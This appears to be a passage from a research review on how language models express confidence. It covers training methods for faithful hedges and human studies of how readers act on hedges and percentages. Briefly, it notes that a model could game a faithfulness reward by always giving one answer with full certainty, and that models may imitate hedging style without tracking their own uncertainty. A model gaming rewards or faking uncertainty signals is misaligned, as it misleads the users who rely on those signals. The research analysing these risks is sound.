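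In the ten-sample case, the target is 0.62 if A is correct and 0.15 if all three answers are wrong. A's consistency is 0.6 either way, so the target still depends mostly on correctness. Like semantic entropy, the target is calculated for each question rather than each answer, so a reply of "C" should express the same confidence as a reply of "A".

The method calibrated stated confidence well. On the two datasets used for training, the average ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.265 to 0.075 in Llama 3 8B and from 0.273 to 0.078 in Mistral 7B. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.64 in Llama and from 0.61 to 0.73 in Mistral. When the target was only the share of correct samples, the ECE was 0.102 in Llama and 0.148 in Mistral.

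None of these results shows that stated confidence became more faithful. For example, Damani and colleagues' reward should train a model to state low confidence in a false answer even if it gives that answer in every sample.

### Training towards internal confidence

#### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

Eikema and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the models' own sampled answers, with hedges already matched to how consistent the samples were. The table shows the resulting cMFG on PopQA.

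| Model | Original | Told to hedge | Trained on hedges within the sentence | Trained on hedges added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

A constant medium-strength hedge would score about 0.75, so these figures alone don't prove that the hedges were informative. But the trained models varied their hedges a lot. After OLMo2 13B learned to hedge within the sentence, it used "impossible" in 34% of its answers, "almost impossible" in 20% and "somewhat doubtful" in 16%. If we assigned the same mix of phrases to its answers at random, and took each phrase at the middle of its range, cMFG would be only about 0.63. The model actually scored 0.78, so its hedges do carry information about its confidence.

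The improvement also held on two other sets of factual questions, where this model scored 0.76 and 0.77, and with another list of phrases, where it scored 0.80.

Training reduced the model's accuracy slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA, from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions and from 66.1% to 65.7% on TriviaQA. The test counts an answer as correct if the right name appears anywhere in it, so "It is almost impossible that it was Woody Allen" counts as correct when the right answer is Woody Allen.

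To check whether the answers had shifted, Eikema and colleagues grouped 20 samples from before and 20 from after training by meaning. They then computed the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of samples with meaning c before and after training. If ten samples split six, three and one among three meanings before training, and seven, two and one after it, the difference is 0.1. Two sets of samples from an unchanged model also differ by chance, so the researchers used that difference as a baseline. The difference between the trained and original models was close to this baseline. Training on hedges at the end of the answer shifted the answers less than telling the original model to hedge did. In terms of the earlier table, this training mostly changed the wording.

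Training also made 94 of the 932 answers with hedges inside the sentence less faithful than the original model's. The largest drops came on questions where the model was very confident. Its original unhedged answers to these questions had been faithful, and training added unnecessary doubt. Among answers with the hedge at the end, 196 had a faithfulness below 0.5, and 72% of these contained "impossible" or "almost impossible".

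#### Rewarding faithful scores

In Liu, Caciularu and colleagues' reinforcement learning stage, the model writes 32 answers to each question, with a confidence score after each sentence. The answers also serve as samples for measuring its internal confidence. The main part of the reward compares the stated score c for each sentence with the measured confidence g:

faithfulness reward = average of 1 − (c − g)²

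The part of the reward that penalizes the squared gap between stated and measured confidence has a weight of 12. Correctness and calibration each have a weight of 1, and two terms for output format each have a weight of 3. In a one-sentence answer, stating 0.9 when the measured confidence is 0.6 lowers the reward by 12 × 0.3² = 1.08, slightly more than the correctness reward lost for a wrong answer.

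The training algorithm subtracts the average reward of the 32 answers from the reward of each one. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues add a second judgement. They ask the model to predict how faithful its scores are and compare this prediction with the share of scores that are actually within 0.10 of the measured confidence:

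Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

If an answer's faithfulness reward is above the group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Suppose that part is 0.5 and all the scores in the answer are within 0.10. If the model predicted a faithfulness of 0.9, Z is 0.99 and the part grows to about 1.0. If it predicted 0.2, Z is 0.36 and the part grows only to 0.68. Training thus favours answers in which the model gave faithful scores and predicted that they were faithful.

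The table gives averages over ten datasets. For the second row, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues ran their own test of Eikema and colleagues' method, which produces hedges instead of scores.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: cMFG* | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3 8B: cMFG* | Qwen3 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
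| Reinforcement learning without Z | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Reinforcement learning with Z | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

Both models score high in the last row, but part of the gain came from fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 200 questions from each of the ten evaluation tasks, labelled with measured confidence. This alone raised Llama's cMFG* from 0.60 to 0.72. Without this stage, Qwen's final average was about 0.69 instead of 0.83, while Llama's stayed at about 0.80. The reinforcement learning used only PopQA questions, but the models had already seen confidence labels for all ten tasks, which weakens the evidence that the training transfers to unfamiliar tasks.

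It is also unclear how much the model's predictions about itself contributed. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often produced nonsense after a badly formed tag, which may explain much of Qwen's 0.51. The method is also sensitive to its exact formula. Replacing the square in Z with an absolute difference lowered Llama's score from 0.84 to 0.77, and multiplying by Z instead of 1 + Z lowered it to 0.69. Shuffling the values of Z among the answers during training would show whether accurate self-prediction matters or whether extra weight on the better answers is enough.

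The researchers asked Llama to rate how well its wording matched its confidence on each question. After ordinary reinforcement learning on the highest-rated questions, the model sounded too sure when its internal confidence was low. After training on the lowest-rated ones, it sounded too unsure when its internal confidence was high. Training on a mixture of the two worked best.

Unlike Eikema and colleagues' fine-tuning, this training also changed the answers. Llama's accuracy rose by ten percentage points, which a change in the confidence scores alone couldn't cause. Some of the improved match between stated and internal confidence could therefore come from a shift in internal confidence. In principle, a model can earn the full faithfulness reward by giving the same answer every time and claiming certainty. The correctness and calibration terms discourage this when the answer is wrong, but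 they have much smaller weights.

### Labels that go out of date

A confidence label describes a model at the time of measurement, so later training can make it wrong. Suppose a developer measures a consistency of 0.6 for answer A and trains the model to write "It is likely A". If training on new documents then raises the consistency to 1.0, the hedge the model learned will understate its confidence.

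Base models rarely express doubt, so developers need examples to teach them how, but the examples stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes. Yona, Geva and Matias call this the bootstrapping paradox. Training a model to write "I don't know" about a fact it has learned teaches it to express doubt that doesn't match its internal confidence. Labels from another model cause the same mismatch from the start, because that model has different gaps in its knowledge.

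Eikema and colleagues reduce the problem by training each model on its own samples, in their original proportions. This puts little pressure on the model's answers to change, and the small shift they measured suggests that the labels stayed roughly valid. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues remeasure confidence from the current model's answers during reinforcement learning instead of using fixed labels. The target in Damani and colleagues' reward also changes as the model gets better at the task, and they suggest that this may be one reason the model's calibration carried over to other datasets.

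Neither solution is permanent, because a later round of preference training could remove the hedges again or make the model surer of its answers. Developers would therefore have to measure faithfulness after the last change to the model, not just after the stage that taught it to hedge.

### Imitation or self-monitoring?

A model can also learn when to hedge without using its internal confidence. Models tend to answer less consistently about the little-known people and films in PopQA, so a model could score well with a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a name is rare. Yona, Geva and Matias warn that models may copy the style of faithful hedging in this way. The rule would fail if the model gave consistent answers about an obscure person, or inconsistent answers about an obscure fact concerning a famous one.

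The trained models don't seem to use the simplest version of this rule, which would base the hedge only on the question and so give every answer to it the same hedge. Asked who directed *Anything Else*, Eikema and colleagues' OLMo2 13B wrote "very likely" when it answered Woody Allen and "almost impossible" when it gave another name. A rule that also depended on how famous the answer was could produce this pattern. The hedges also varied among samples naming Allen, from "quite likely" to "certain".

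Success on new datasets isn't conclusive, because rare names are a sign of doubt there too. The increase in Z that Liu, Caciularu and colleagues observed during training is also ambiguous, because a model whose scores are becoming more faithful can raise Z simply by predicting high faithfulness every time.

Yona, Geva and Matias point to three kinds of test that could separate imitation from self-monitoring. The first changes the model's internal state while keeping the text the same. If a hedge depends on that state, the hedge should change too. In the second, another model tries to predict the first model's confidence from the same text. If it can do this as well as the first model can, the first model may be using only information in the text. The third is a game that a model can win only by acting on its own confidence, for example by passing on questions it would get wrong.

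Researchers have run versions of all three tests on models without special training in hedging. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues lowered Gemma 3 27B's confidence rating by replacing activations. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations had only a slight advantage over another model's, on some factual questions. In the games, ratings were clearly linked to choices in Kumaran and colleagues' study but had almost no link to them in Ghosh and colleagues' study.

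These experiments mostly used ratings or probes, so they don't show what a model trained to hedge relies on when it hedges. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found a small set of components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct, and suggested comparing such components across training stages. Comparing them before and after hedge training would show whether the training had connected the model's wording to its uncertainty or only taught it new phrases.

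A simpler test needs no access to activations. A developer could take a model that has learned to hedge and train it on plain sentences stating new facts about some obscure people, but not about others whose names are equally rare. If the model's hedging depends on its internal confidence, it should stop hedging about the people it has learned about and keep hedging about the rest. If it only follows a rule about rare names, it will hedge about both groups.

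## What readers take from added and deleted hedges

A hedge that matches a model's internal confidence can still mislead a reader who interprets it differently. Experiments on readers measure how sure they think the model is, how likely they think its answer is correct, and whether they act on it. These can differ, since a reader who knows the subject may notice that a model sounds unsure and still be certain that its answer is right.

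### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran the closest human test of a signal-driven edit in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They used multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia answers from a small version of GPT-4o. They measured the models' confidence by the probability of the chosen option for multiple-choice questions and by P(True) for trivia, and picked questions from all levels of confidence. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each was correct, without seeing the model's probabilities.

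In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. In the second, another 179 read explanations in which the model had to include the wording "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each question appeared in all three versions, spread across different participants, regardless of the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, the researchers then kept only the ratings where the two matched. No participant used a system with matched wording, so the result is a simulation based on real ratings.

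The table compares the model's confidence and the readers' estimates with whether the answers were correct.

| Score | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| ECE, readers of default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| ECE, readers of matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUROC, model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC, readers of default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
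| AUROC, readers of matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Readers who saw the default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated them fairly well. Explanations worded to match those probabilities, using only three levels of confidence, closed between about a third and two thirds of the gap between readers and models.

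Steyvers and colleagues improved the simulation's results by choosing the boundaries between the three wordings that scored best on the same ratings. For GPT-4o, "I am sure" covered every answer with a confidence above 0.60, which Eikema and colleagues' table would call only "likely". The wording was therefore tuned to correctness and didn't strictly reflect the model's confidence. But the improvement didn't depend entirely on choosing the best boundaries. Averaged over all the settings the researchers tried for GPT-3.5, the readers' AUROC was still 0.65 and their ECE 0.20, both better than with default explanations.

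Readers may also have reacted to changes in the explanations' content. When GPT-3.5 was asked to explain why it was not sure that two colliding carts would have the same velocity, it raised a false doubt about their direction. In a shorter version, it ended by naming a different option as correct. A third experiment, with 81 people, came closer to editing after generation because the models rewrote their finished default explanations to sound more or less sure. When these rewrites were matched to the models' internal confidence, readers reached an AUROC of 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2.

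In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves. The better estimates from matched wording did not make these answers more accurate, because participants could recognise a doubtful answer but lacked the knowledge to correct it. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

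#### Longer explanations sound surer

The second experiment also varied length. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34, while some participants saw only the hedge and the answer. Across the three models, readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers. The extra text did not help them find errors, as their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

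When an editor adds a hedge and a paragraph of reasons, the hedge may therefore lower readers' confidence while the reasons raise it. A filter that shortens answers could raise readers' confidence by removing a hedge, but also lower it by removing some of the text that made the answer persuasive.

### A deleted hedge leaves a confident sentence

Zhou and colleagues, who traced the bias against hedges in preference data, also tested how people act on particular phrases. They showed 25 participants questions about little-known capital cities, each with only the opening of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's". Without seeing the answer, participants chose whether to rely on it or look it up later.

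People relied on the system nearly 90% of the time after both expressions of certainty and plain openings such as "The answer is", but only about 10% of the time after expressions of doubt. After phrases that fell between certainty and doubt, some participants relied on it and others did not.

These readers treated plain sentences like explicit claims of certainty, so deleting a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but maybe" would have moved them from mostly checking answers to mostly trusting them. The size of the effect probably depends on the setting, because readers who see a whole answer can also judge its content.

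### Hedges placed at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested something close to a blind edit. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resource. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw replies from a fictional AI search engine. These replies were adapted from real Microsoft Copilot replies and were right on four questions and wrong on four.

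One of these three groups saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges on a randomly selected half of the replies, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to be hedged. One of these two groups saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me"), and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of each reply stayed the same.

| Measure | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
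|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | n/a | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | n/a | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly lowered readers' agreement, confidence and wish to use the system compared with unhedged replies, and significantly raised readers' accuracy. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these measures. Neither kind changed how competent and trustworthy readers thought the system was.

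In the original experiment, accuracy rose by about nine percentage points with first-person hedges, but later papers sometimes report the result differently. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that hedging lowered acceptance "without improving accuracy".

Most participants didn't suspect that the hedges were arbitrary. Of the 186 who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question, for example because its sources conflicted. Three guessed that a certainty score below some level triggered the message. Others suggested that the hedges were meant to avoid liability or make the system seem more human. First-person hedges led more people to blame the system's limits (20.7%, compared with 7.4% for impersonal hedges), which may help explain why they had more effect.

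### Relying less and relying selectively

Readers who agree with a system less often may be accepting fewer of its answers, right and wrong alike (a general fall in reliance), or mainly rejecting the wrong ones (selective reliance). A fall in agreement alone therefore doesn't show that they have become better at using the system.

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and a reader accepts 80% of unhedged answers and 40% of hedged ones. An editor adds hedges to 50 of the answers.

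| Where the hedges go | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 48 | 32 | 60% |
| At random: 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| Mostly on errors: 15 right answers and 35 wrong ones | 42 | 18 | 70% |

Both ways of placing the hedges cut the number of accepted answers from 80 to 60. With random placement, the proportion of accepted answers that are right stays the same. Measuring only acceptance would not distinguish the two placements.

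If a blind edit adds hedges equally often to right and wrong answers, and readers have nothing else to go on, it can only lower their confidence in both kinds of answer alike. This is the same argument as for blind edits and internal confidence, applied to correctness. Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment supports it, because the three wordings were unrelated to the model's confidence before the researchers selected the matching ratings. Across all the ratings, including those not selected, readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations, slightly worse than the 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the default explanations.

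#### Why random hedges could still raise accuracy

Readers often have other cues to whether an answer is right, and a hedge can prompt them to look. Suppose the reader in the example checks every hedged answer, then accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. With 50 hedges placed at random, the reader accepts 51 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so 68% of the accepted answers are right. The reader separates right answers from wrong ones by checking, and the hedges only determine which answers get checked. If the editor hedged all 100 answers, 77% of the accepted answers would be right, but the reader would have to check twice as many.

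This plausibly explains the gain in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the replies contained links and participants could search the web. In the first-person group, people reported searching on 34% of the questions with hedged replies and 23% of those with unhedged ones. An exploratory analysis found that first-person hedges lowered agreement with correct replies only from 92% to 89%, but agreement with wrong replies from 56% to 48%. Impersonal hedges lowered agreement with correct replies from 95% to 83% and with wrong ones from 67% to 52%. Even so, people accepted about half of the wrong replies that came with a hedge, while those without AI gave the same wrong answer only 35% of the time.

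Distrusting the system also helped because it was right only half the time, while participants who worked without it were right 74% of the time. If the system had been right 90% of the time, hedges that sent readers back to their own research could easily have lowered their accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that random hedges can help readers who have a good alternative to a bad system, but it provides little evidence about readers who don't.

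### Can readers tell a well-placed hedge from a misplaced one?

Poelitz and colleagues compared hedges placed on known errors with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty. In their task, a person describes a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 chooses one from 24 similar pieces. The 210 participants read recordings of these exchanges and judged whether the model had picked the right piece, how confident it sounded, and whether they would accept the move. The model was right in 36% of the moves.

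One group read the model's original messages. Three other groups read messages with an added description of the chosen piece. For one of these groups, the researchers also used the answer key to add hedges to about half of the messages with wrong moves. For another, they added the same hedges wherever the probabilities the model gave for the pieces in a separate request were widely spread. A fifth group read the original messages and could also see the puzzle board.

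| Message | How confident the model sounded (0–100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With description | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With description, hedges on known errors | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original, board visible | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% |

Hedges placed on known errors let readers judge moves about as well as if they could see the board. Hedges based on the model's uncertainty made the model sound just as unsure but did not help readers choose. With these hedges, readers accepted right moves about 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 21.5 points for descriptions without hedges, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

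The model's uncertainty was only slightly better than chance at identifying its errors. The researchers hedged 42 moves because of that uncertainty, and 29 of them (69%) were wrong. If they had chosen moves to hedge at random, about 64% would have been wrong.

Readers noticed the hedges but couldn't tell which ones were misplaced. For wrong moves with a hedge based on the model's uncertainty, perceived confidence was 34, compared with 86 when the same moves had only a description. For right moves, it was 35 with such a hedge and 88 without. The hedges reduced acceptance of right moves from 87% to 49%, more than they reduced acceptance of wrong moves, which fell from 57% to 41%. These breakdowns rest on few moves, and the drop on right moves is only descriptive, but they suggest that a reader with no independent evidence has to take a hedge at face value.

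The descriptions improved readers' judgements without changing how confident the model sounded. A phrase such as "the blue spiral piece" let readers compare the choice with the instruction. An editor without a good confidence signal may therefore help readers more by adding details they can check than by adding hedges.

#### Hedges that persuade

A mild hedge can also make an answer more convincing. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to rate factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0% to 100%, before and after they read an AI response. The responses varied in detail and in how confident they sounded. Beliefs tended to change most after detailed responses with medium confidence. Very confident responses also shifted people's ratings but were less likely to make them switch sides.

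When the AI sounded unsure, people more often moved against its position, and in many of these cases they had misunderstood which side it had taken. Whether or not the model was actually unsure, a filter that adds "probably" to detailed answers might therefore increase their influence, while one that adds heavy doubt might obscure the answer.

### Do readers learn to ignore empty hedges?

A reader who repeatedly sees hedges on answers that turn out to be right might start ignoring the hedges. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) model how this could happen. They told 200 participants that an AI was judging which colour of dots was more common in a short animation. In each of 50 rounds, the AI gave its confidence as a percentage, the participants guessed whether it was right, and they received immediate feedback. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the stated confidence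 could help participants guess.

People learned to adjust for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident. Their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten with the overconfident AI, and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one. They had more trouble when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that group, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants hardly learned the pattern.

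Li and Steyvers describe a reader's estimate that the AI is right with two numbers:

log-odds of the estimate = b + w × log-odds of the stated confidence

Here b is the reader's general trust and w is the reader's sensitivity to stated confidence, so a reader with w = 0 ignores it. After each round, the reader changes w in proportion to the product of the error in the estimate and the log-odds of the stated confidence.

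Suppose the AI is right half the time whatever confidence it states. When it states 90%, a reader with a positive w expects too much, so the error is negative on average and w falls. When it states 10%, the reader expects too little and the error is positive on average, but w falls again because the log-odds of 10% are negative. It should keep falling towards zero, where the reader no longer responds to stated confidence.

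Li and Steyvers did not test this case, because stated confidence was informative in all of their conditions. Among people who failed to learn the reversed pattern, the average w fell from a positive starting value to 0.01, so people can come to ignore a signal they don't understand. But that isn't direct evidence about hedges or about an uninformative signal. Kim and colleagues used random hedges, but they asked only eight questions and gave no feedback, so readers had little chance to learn.

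Zhou and colleagues came closest with words. In 50 rounds of capital-city questions with feedback, they gave some participants an AI whose expressions of certainty and doubt always matched its correctness. Over the whole game, these participants made the right choice 97% of the time. For other participants, five of the first 20 answers had misleading wording:

| Misleading answers in the first 20 rounds | Right choices in those 20 rounds | Right choices in the 30 reliable rounds that followed |
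|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers that sounded certain | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers that sounded doubtful | 66% | 98% |

Readers recovered from unnecessary doubt but not fully from false certainty. After false certainty, they also trusted doubtful answers more often (9% of the time, compared with 3%), although every doubtful answer they saw was wrong. False certainty can thus weaken the effect of expressions of doubt. Because readers treat plain statements much like claims of certainty, deleting the hedges from a few wrong answers might do similar lasting damage.

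Researchers testing whether readers learn to ignore empty hedges would have to add hedges at random for many rounds and then switch to informative ones. Readers who had learned to ignore the hedges would be slow to use them after the switch. This learning may be weaker outside the laboratory, because users often don't find out whether an answer was right.

### One phrase, many probabilities

Even an attentive reader may not attach the intended probability to a hedge. Terranova and colleagues had ten native speakers of each of seven languages put bounds on the confidence expressed in 80 answers by GPT-5 mini. The averages cover expressions from very unsure to very sure.

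| Language | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| English | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| German | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| French | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Japanese | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Hindi | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

The languages differed most at the two ends of the scale and least for moderate expressions. Japanese speakers, for example, gave lower values to the most certain expressions than speakers of the other languages did. A multilingual service that uses the same table of phrases for every language could therefore produce hedges that are too strong or too weak for some readers.

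Some of the variation may come from the phrases themselves, which weren't necessarily translations of one another. An Italian phrase for low confidence may be stronger than its Japanese counterpart. The averages also hide disagreement within each language, where two people sometimes gave ranges for the same phrase that didn't overlap. The real disagreement could be larger, because Terranova and colleagues excluded people who gave very low values to confident expressions or high values to doubtful ones. This removed three of the ten Hindi speakers, some of whom may have been reporting how they understood the phrases.

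#### When models and people mean different things

Readers can also take a phrase to express a different level of confidence than it does when a model uses it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined psychological studies going back to 1967 into a table of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 human ratings each. In the table, "impossible" has a value of 0, "toss-up" 0.50 and "definite" 0.99. They then asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to answer questions using such expressions and checked whether the human values predicted which answers were right.

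They did so better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where answers that would sound surer to people were less likely to be right. Duan and colleagues then recalculated the values of each model's expressions from how often its answers were correct. Models often used words such as "possible" with much less uncertainty than people attach to them.

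These new values measure correctness, not internal confidence. If a model gets most questions in a dataset right, almost any word it uses there will have a high value, so part of the difference may reflect easy questions. Liu and Cohan's results on the meaning of models' hedges suggest that values learned on one task may also not apply to another.

Because of this difference, it still matters who chooses the hedge. Suppose a model writes "possible" when its confidence is 0.8, and the reader takes it to mean about a half. The hedge carries information, but the reader underestimates the model's confidence by about 0.3. An editor that picks phrases using human ratings, as Eikema and colleagues' procedure does, avoids this error for a typical reader. A prompt that only tells the model to hedge leaves the wording to the model, so the error can remain. Using language models to rate the phrases,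 as Yeh and colleagues do, could reintroduce the error.

### Words or numbers?

A signal-driven editor could avoid the disagreement over phrases by giving a number, as in "It is A (60%)." Li and Steyvers' participants learned to use and correct such percentages within 50 rounds. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found words more intuitive than numbers and often misread numerical uncertainty, even when they were experts.

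A number can also look more exact than the measurement behind it. With ten samples, an estimate of 0.6 plus or minus one standard error spans 0.30, slightly wider than the ranges that readers in Terranova and colleagues' study assigned to verbal hedges. An editor that draws only ten samples therefore loses little precision by writing "likely" instead of a number. With hundreds of samples, the estimate is more precise, and using a word would lose that precision.

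The best form also depends on where the figure comes from. When models state their own confidence, their numbers tend to be less well calibrated than their hedges, but that is not a reason to avoid numbers that a program computes from samples. None of these experiments gave readers the same measured confidence in both words and numbers, so the effect of the form alone remains unclear.

Readers may also misunderstand what a number measures. A reader who sees "60%" will probably take it as the chance that the answer is correct, which is what Steyvers and colleagues asked their participants to estimate. If the figure is instead how often the model gave the same answer across repeated samples, the chance that the answer is correct could be much lower. "The model gave this answer in 6 of 10 attempts" avoids that confusion, though readers would still need to know how often such answers are right.
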